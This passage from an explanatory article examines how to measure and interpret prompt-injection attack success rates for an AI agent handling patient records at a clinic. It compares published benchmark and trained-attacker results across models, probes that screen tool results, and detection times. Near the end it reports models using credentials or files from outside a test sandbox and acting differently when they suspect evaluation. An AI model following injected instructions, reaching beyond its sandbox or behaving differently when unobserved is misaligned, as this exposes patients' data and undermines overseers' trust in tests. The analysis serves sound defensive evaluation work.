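With p at 0.5% and d at 10%, he succeeds 4.8% of the time. With d at 1%, he succeeds 33% of the time, and without detection he would almost always succeed eventually. A filter that rarely detects an attack can therefore still be useful as an alarm, if someone acts on its alerts and false alarms don't cause real ones to be missed. The lock must also be tied to an identity, and the author of a malicious letter can change his name.

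Once an attack has worked, how much data it exposes depends on how quickly the clinic responds. An attacker who can read one record per request and sends 60 requests an hour gets ten records if the clinic stops him after ten minutes. If he starts on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, he gets 3,600, even though the success rate per attempt is the same. The clinic can measure its response by running test attacks without warning its staff, then recording how long it takes for the first alarm to go off and for someone to cut off access.

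### Published results for current models

Developers' injection tests usually cover a model or a product, not a clinic's whole system. Anthropic's cards include results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection contest described earlier. The September edition has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Participants in Gray Swan's public competitions wrote the attacks, which worked well across several models. The test is static because Gray Swan replays these attacks, although people originally revised them against other models.

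The July figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and the September ones from Anthropic's card. They give the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
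| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

Opus 5's attack success rate more than doubled between July and September. The September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Testers had also started running the Claude models with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic reports that these handovers did not make attacks more successful, so the new attacks are the more likely cause. Comparing Opus 5's July rate with another model's September rate could therefore make a change in the test look like a difference between the models.

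Within a column, the Claude models' results are broadly comparable with each other, but less so with those of other companies' models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If they do, the table understates Claude's lead. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the results and has an interest in them.

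The card gives counts for Fable 5.1, so readers can calculate an interval around its success rate. Five successes in 7,124 runs give about 0.03% to 0.16% per attempt if the runs were independent. For Fable 5, the card reports a rate of 0.6% for one attempt, but 1.13% for runs with a handover and 1.43% for runs without one. Both rates are above 0.6%, so the overall figure can't be their plain average, and it may weight the scenarios differently.

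Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer through the screen, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The clinic's agent calls tools, so the tool-use figure is the closest match.

The table's figures for OpenAI and Google are Gray Swan's measurements, and the companies may report a different measure in their own publications. VentureBeat compared the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that Anthropic reported success rates over campaigns of up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. The clinic can't use those results to rank the two models. It also can't combine the table with Gray Swan's public tracker, which ranked Gemini 4 Argon best at 2.3% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 has a lower rate in the table, 1.0%, so the tracker probably used different attacks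 or left that model out.

### A trained attacker, with and without safeguards

A second test in the September card used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the attacker on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive, but the attacker had adapted more to the scenarios than to the models under test.

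Each model faced the attacks with and without probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. These are the results for models that reason before they answer:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
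| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78% but broken scenarios by only 42%. The second figure matters more to an operator whose attackers can keep trying. An attacker trained against the probes might also get past them more often.

Fable 5.1, the best model on Gray Swan's benchmark, was the worst of these three. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, 15 replayed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. The trained attacker, tested in different scenarios, succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. It had unusual advantages, including practice on the test tasks. Still, the benchmark result alone would have given a very different impression of the model.

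Some of the differences are probably due to chance. When Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning first, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the probes on (0.20%) than with them off (0.15%), a difference of 16 successes against 12 in 8,000 attempts each. Those 8,000 attempts also come from only 40 scenarios, so they are much weaker evidence about new scenarios than 8,000 independent attempts would be. For Fable 5.1 with probes, 18 of the 40 scenarios were broken, which gives a 95% interval of 31% to 60% for the share of scenarios broken, assuming the scenarios are a random sample.

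Between two earlier releases, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, successful attacks shifted from coding to computer use. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt and 63.0% within 100, while none succeeded in computer use. It also reports that no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, but attacks through a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An operator who upgrades the model therefore needs to repeat the test.

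Opus 5's browser result also looks better than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. By the calculation used earlier, that is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios. In the September card, the browser attacks came from tests on the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic says they still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off, so the result applies to the whole product and may not carry over to a clinic that uses the model alone.

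### Beyond injection, and beyond the test

These results don't cover a curious employee who asks for a colleague's file, and models can rank differently on such requests. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks, some of which involved unauthorised data collection, while Opus 5 refused 93.8%. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of the gap, but the test provides no evidence that the model with the lowest injection rate is also the best at refusing an insider.

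Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports similarly mixed results. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but it refused malicious requests in coding and computer use less often than any other model in the comparison.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that resists an injection partly because the scenario looks artificial might follow the same instruction in a real letter. The clinic can make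 its test more realistic by inventing records in the same format as its real ones, but it can't be sure that the model will treat them as real.

An agent can also misuse its access with no attacker involved, and an attack success rate would not count those cases. Anthropic ran the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could not be solved from inside it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1.

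### What has to accompany a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success rates are often ambiguous and that the code released with a study often omits the calculation. Readers usually can't resolve the ambiguity unless the testers kept detailed logs. A usable report on a deployed agent would contain at least the following, shown here with invented results for the clinic.

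| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model release and settings, with every database rule, filter and tool limit that was on |
| Attacker | An outsider who can send letters and knows which filters the clinic uses |
| Attempts | Up to ten letters for each of 500 goals, revised after every failure |
| Meaning of success | A patient's data in text that the attacker received |
| Successes | 4 of 500 goals, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.0% |
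| Judge | A program, with a person checking every success and a random sample of failures |
| Records exposed | 1, 1, 1 and 40 |
| Detection | Alarms in three of the four cases, the slowest after nine hours |
| False blocks | 12 of 2,000 legitimate requests |

With these facts, the clinic can roughly estimate the harm. If 100 such attackers each pursued one goal in a year, they would expose about nine records on average. The single leak of 40 records accounts for eight of those, so the estimate would have been less than one if the test had happened to miss that leak.
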